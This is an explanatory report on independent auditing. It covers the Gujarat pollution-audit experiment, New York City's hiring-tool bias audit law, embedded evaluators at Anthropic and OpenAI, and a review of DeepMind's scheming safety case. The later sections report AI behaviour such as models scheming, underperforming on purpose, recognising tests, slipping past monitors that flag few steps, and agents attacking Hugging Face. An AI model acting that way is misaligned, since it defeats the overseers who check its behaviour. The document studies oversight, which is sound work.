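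Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to remove the auditor's conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors measured factory pollution, so the results do not concern AI. But the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements and then see whether the factories became cleaner, which few studies of auditing can do.

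### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator did little to check the work, though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

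Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants in the ordinary system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

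- Assignment. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Fixed pay. The auditor received about $900 per audit from a central pool, whatever the report said. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks. A back-check is an unannounced repeat of part of an auditor's work by someone else, to test the auditor. Each reading had a 20% chance of one. Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
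- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

If the researchers picked visits to back-check independently, each with a 20% chance, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits had an 89% chance that at least one of them would be back-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

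### How many reports were false

Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked plants in both groups. Under the ordinary system, 56% of the back-check readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, so they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For fine particles from chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster, so the auditors had evidently made up many of their numbers.

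The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, which suggests that some auditors still invented results.

### The same auditors under both systems

To test whether the new terms had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant in the new system than at one in the ordinary system. The gap among all auditors was 15 points, so a change in which firms did the work cannot explain the result. The extra income alone cannot explain it either, since a firm with more money could have done better work at all its plants.

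A firm could have sent its most careful staff to the plants with back-checks, but it would have done so because of the new rules. A stricter comparison of the same firms, which subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's, also suggests more honest reporting. But it uses far fewer readings, and its result could be due to chance.

### Why the experiment cannot separate the four changes

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If a pool pays the fee but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if leniency still wins clients. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and auditors whose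 work nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell gradually during the first year, then rose sharply when the accuracy payments began. There was no such rise in the other group. This suggests that the payments made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise when the payments began, so something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check.

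The Gujarat results do not show whether the central pool would work on its own, even though a government might want to copy only that part because it could be the easiest to introduce.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, the average reading was 191 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was 203, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre. That would leave a typical plant far above the limit, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

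A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also account for part of the 0.21 effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over. Honest AI audits may likewise change little if nobody is likely to penalise a company for a bad result.

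Duflo and colleagues put the benefit of the reform at about $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300. They call these figures tentative, and their estimate of cleanup costs includes only equipment.

### Extra inspections without better targeting

At the same time as the audit experiment, the same economists tested a simpler remedy, more frequent government inspections. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

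*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, gives more detail from a preliminary analysis. Recently retired staff of the regulator made the extra visits, which raised the average from about two a year to four. Plants received more citations for violations and more threats of closure, but their pollution did not fall significantly.

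Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose where to go, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the staff expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct trial of targeted visits.

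Random checks worked better on auditors than on plants, probably because any auditor could lose money or future work over an inaccurate reading. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an inspector. Audits and inspections could support each other, since the researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and honest audits could supply that information.

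A government that orders the same yearly audit for every AI system may repeat the mistake of the extra inspections and spend much of its auditors' time on systems that do little harm. It could instead combine targeted checks with a small random sample, like an agency choosing which files to reread.

### Repeating an AI audit

Gujarat limits chimney particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second technician can measure the same chimney a week later. Many AI audits have no such limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for auditing the most capable AI systems. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If one auditor judges a company's safeguards adequate and another disagrees,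 a back-check cannot settle who is right. Paying for accuracy would then reward auditors for guessing what the back-checker will think.

Some parts of an AI audit can still be repeated exactly. Suppose an auditor reports that the software in the invented housing case misclassified payments in four of 200 test files. A second auditor could run the same files through a saved copy of the same version and confirm that the agency uses that version. An auditor's pay could depend only on these repeatable parts.

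For the rest, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor redo some audits with the same access, and measuring how often the auditors agree. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the criteria are too vague. In King County, joint visits similarly showed which food safety rules confused inspectors.

Two auditors who agree may still have missed the same fault, so the back-checker should add some new test cases as well as repeating the old ones.

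### Few auditors, and the cost of rotation

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and certified auditors offered to do more audits than the plants in the new system required. Advanced AI has far fewer auditors relative to the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable systems, and many experts own shares in the companies that build them. Under purely random assignment, a specialist in cyberattacks might get an audit about biological weapons.

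An assigning body could instead choose only auditors who are qualified for the particular job and have no financial stake in the company. The lead auditor could bring in specialists for narrow tasks. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. A guaranteed fee might attract new firms, but the Gujarat experiment showed only that already certified auditors wanted better-paid work. The shortage may be less severe for simpler software, such as a benefits calculator.

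Rotation, one of Laux's principles, can lose expertise, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand the client. Rotation also seems to matter less than who hires the auditor, because auditors in Gujarat were filing false reports when the three-year limit was already in force. An AI company could keep the same assigned auditor for, say, four years, provided it could neither dismiss the auditor nor set the fee. Back-checks would help reveal whether the auditor had grown too friendly with the company.

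### Proposals for assigned auditors and pooled fees

In every audit market that Duflo and her colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. New York City's later law on hiring software also leaves employers to pay their auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues, including Daniel Ho of the veterans and restaurant studies, compared audit systems in many industries and concluded that it would be critical for AI auditors to be chosen and paid independently.

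Other proposals would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to general-purpose models to auditors the developer did not select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having public bodies appoint private auditors. Public appointment would reduce conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of skills, but the extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and private auditors might get less access to evidence than a public authority would. A law requiring companies to open their records to the appointed auditor could reduce the access problem.

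Brundage and colleagues list a funding pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers as possible ways to pay auditors. They recommend none of these yet because the evidence is limited, but they urge progress by the end of 2026. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a body to provide accreditation, funding and independence for AI evaluators. It argued that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since some governments run their own tests, but the Gujarat reform addressed the same problem of companies choosing their own assessors.

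A levy would most resemble the Gujarat pool if each company's share did not depend on its audit results. But the Gujarat money came from research funds, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they pay when things go wrong, though only for harms their policies cover, which might not include a woman being wrongly refused housing support.

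A pool run by the government would be a poor safeguard for the government's own software, because ministers who wanted to keep a scheme like Robodebt could appoint a lenient auditor. It would be safer to have a national audit office that answers to parliament assign the auditors. The office could begin with a trial in which half of the agencies chose their own auditors and it assigned auditors to the other half, with back-checks in both groups.

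## Mandatory outside audits: New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires outside audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The law could fail because employers choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. It could also fail because the audits measure too little, because employers can place themselves outside its scope, or because the city does not enforce it.

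### What employers have to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

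The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so employers can't easily predict what breaking it would cost. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. Candidates cannot sue under Local Law 144, so enforcement depends on the department.

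These duties fall on employers, although most of them rent their tools from software companies. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over a developer in another state, so the auditor often cannot examine the tool's training data or inner workings.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

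American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under federal discrimination law.

With only 200 candidates, the figure is also uncertain. Chance could produce a ratio of 0.6 when the tool's true ratio was anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.86.

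The ratio does not measure how well the tool predicts who will do the job well, since a tool that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1. A low ratio also does not show whether the tool undervalued women or whether female applicants were less likely to have a required licence.

The audit may not show what recruiters do with the tool's output either. If recruiters accept the tool's list, the ratio stays at 0.6. If they reconsider the women the tool rejected and bring back 20 of them, men and women advance at the same rate. If they remove ten more women from the list, the ratio falls to 0.4. An audit of the tool alone would report 0.6 in all three cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open whether an audit should cover the tool or the whole decision process.

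Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can miss large differences between groups. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.11.

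### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and several universities, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law did make some disparities public.

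Missing data could hide other disparities, because many candidates do not state their race or sex. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be from 33% to 50%, and the ratio from 0.67 to 1.

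In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of at least some candidates was missing. Where the audits disclosed how many, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which all these candidates belonged to one group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these candidates had the same mix of groups as the others.

The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten equally large employers pool their data, and the tool selects half of the men at each. It also selects half of the women at nine of them, but only 30% at the tenth, which uses a different cut-off. The tenth employer's own ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.96. Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

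Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. Some of that testing was nearly worthless because, as Gerchick and colleagues found, it used invented candidates with scores from a random number generator. Random scores would produce ratios near 1 for any large groups, however the real tool behaved.

Some employers and vendors nevertheless presented the results as proof of fairness. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most candidates. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

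### How a human reviewer can keep a tool out of scope

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgment.

Suppose an employer's hiring policy gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's opinion 40% and references 20%. The score does not outweigh every other criterion, so according to the policy the employer needs no audit. But the recruiter has only 90 seconds to read each application, sees the score first and nearly always agrees with it. In practice, the score decides who advances. The department might well conclude that the law applies, but it would have to examine the hiring process to find out.

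The employer makes the initial judgment about whether the law covers its tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgment, which gives employers the wrong incentive. A recruiter who defers to the tool out of automation bias increases its real influence, but her presence still supports the claim that a person decides. Green found a similar weakness in bans on decisions made "solely" by a machine. New York's test is somewhat stricter, because it covers a tool that carries the most weight even when a person is involved. Some employers seem not to have understood this, since they told candidates only that they did not rely solely on automated tools.

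*Null Compliance* reports that its researchers knew of no vendor whose product completely replaced human discretion, so in nearly every case, whether the law applies depends on how much a tool assists the people using it. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties, and a woman who applies to both may be protected by an audit at only one.

In the law's defence, the scope rule may encourage some employers to give tools less weight, which could be good if recruiters then judge applications carefully themselves. But the law doesn't require employers to show that they do. Records of how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking would help a little to show this, though frequent agreement might just mean that the ranking is good. Inserting some deliberately wrong scores would better test whether recruiters exercise any discretion.

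### The search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence of compliance as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

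| | Employers searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both documents. The sample does not represent all of the city's employers, because the researchers built it mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. They also included employers whose audits they had already found, which may have raised the 5% audit rate.

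A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or have published one that the students did not find. Some of these explanations involve a violation, but an outsider cannot tell which one applies. The researchers, who call this situation "null compliance", could therefore count employers that had complied but could not estimate how many had not.

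They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools reduces bias from them, but nobody knows whether the recruiters who took over were fairer.

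Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine. In the reports the students found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but it suggests that the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

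### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review in detail. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

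The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and whether the companies had published the results properly. The department did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" in these reviews or consult the city's technology office about possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

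The 17 are potential violations, and further investigation might clear some of them. But the department probably missed more than the comparison shows. The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the sample excluded any company that used a covered tool and published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, but when the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

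Six months before the Comptroller's report, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, and she described its approach as "education-first". The low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying, because some calls were misdirected and candidates may not know that a tool has scored them. Even those who do know cannot see how much weight the employer gives the score.

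In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints from start to finish, review audits more thoroughly, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Enforcement therefore still depended on complaints from candidates, who usually cannot see violations.

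### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing software and chatbots. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

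These changes could remedy the shortage of staff and expertise that Mayuga described. Their effect will depend partly on whether the department starts looking for violations itself, which it declined to do in 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### Which repairs would help

Stricter enforcement alone might lead more employers to claim that their tools are outside the law's scope. *Null Compliance* therefore recommends covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Employers would then need an audit even when a recruiter is involved.

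Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit their audits to a public register. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and a register would preserve both. The city could go further and require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. A missing filing would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the statements. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also cites null compliance as a limit on the law and urges agencies to monitor the market more actively.

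To improve what the audits measure, auditors would need each employer's own data and cut-off scores, and would have to follow candidates through to the recruiters' decisions. A wider scope or better enforcement would not achieve this. *Null Compliance* also suggests that employers report results for whatever they would use in place of the tool. If a company's recruiters had an impact ratio of 0.5 for women when working alone and 0.6 when using the tool, dropping the tool because of a bad audit would leave women worse off.

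## Outside evaluators at AI companies

New York requires employers to hire an outside auditor, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems have mostly judged for themselves whether a model is safe to use and release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The first results show that evaluators can learn a lot this way but may be able to publish little of it.

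### Why a company's own staff are not enough

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose a company's agents take ten million steps a day. Someone who reads one every ten seconds gets through 2,700 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so reading them all would take about 3,700 people. The company can instead have software monitor the agents and ask people to read only the steps the software flags. If it flags one step in a thousand, four people can keep up, but they will never see a harmful step that it doesn't flag.

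AI companies' internal monitoring systems have weaknesses that the companies may not know about. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The people who decide whether to release a model also have a stake in the decision, because their company can lose customers and investors if it delays. Outside testers have provided some check on this, but until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being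 tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points to an incident that arose well before there was a finished model to test, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

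Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that METR had started work on these terms. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

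METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

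Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but lacks an examiner's authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove her, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

### What METR found, and what it could not publish

In its first large assessment under high access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice problems in each model. The work took eleven weeks, starting in August 2026, and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. METR examined internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

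They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could freely state these conclusions but not all of its reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, which went far beyond the categories it announced in October. It said it removed the material because it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the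 gaps are.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, but the company refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the evidence from the public but not from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December 2026.

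Granting Byrne's request would allow something like a back-check. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can currently redo the analysis. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator who saw the same material might have reached a different figure.

Private access let METR correct a public impression. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version as less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

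METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a doubt that no one could have raised with any confidence without the private figures.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. They have different jobs:

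- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' recorded reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It chooses its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
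- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

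The table compares that pilot with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person Transluce sends |
| Who pays | METR lives on donations and took no payment for its acceleration study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
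| How long | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and records of earlier training and testing |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
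| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Apollo's main argument for working inside companies is that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce can study at least one unreleased model, but it can't tell the public what it finds. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is separate from the company's managers, but it is not an outside body.

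OpenAI also controls what assessors learn from talking to its employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering, but it can ask assessors to delay publication.

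Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

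These restrictions might matter less if assessors report them fully. Transluce intends to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. New York's hiring audits often lacked that kind of information, so readers could not tell whether a clean result meant there were no problems or the test was too shallow to find them.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

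Outsiders can contribute even without access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the company's safety case. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and the nonprofit SaferAI. Each gave about one day a week for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers break an argument into claims and search for "defeaters",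 doubts that could overturn it. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed them, which kept some of the benefit of a blind check.

DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so DeepMind concludes that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

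The first step depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to sabotage it. Barrett and colleagues object that the safety case never specifies what this oversight involves. They also think the comparison with employees is weak, because AI systems work faster and at greater scale, many copies can fail in the same way at once, and they may produce more than people can read. Reviewers are also vulnerable to automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model. DeepMind had acknowledged some related doubts but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

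Barrett and colleagues support the objection with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, but no stealth.

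The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage. They show that ordinary oversight can let through a disastrous change, but not how often it would miss a deliberately harmful one.

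The reviewers found the second step somewhat better supported. They judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on the tasks it was given, but only weak evidence that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues report no change that the company made as a result. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if the safety case was only research. The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model's documentation came out and too late to affect the model's release.

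### Meta's Oversight Board

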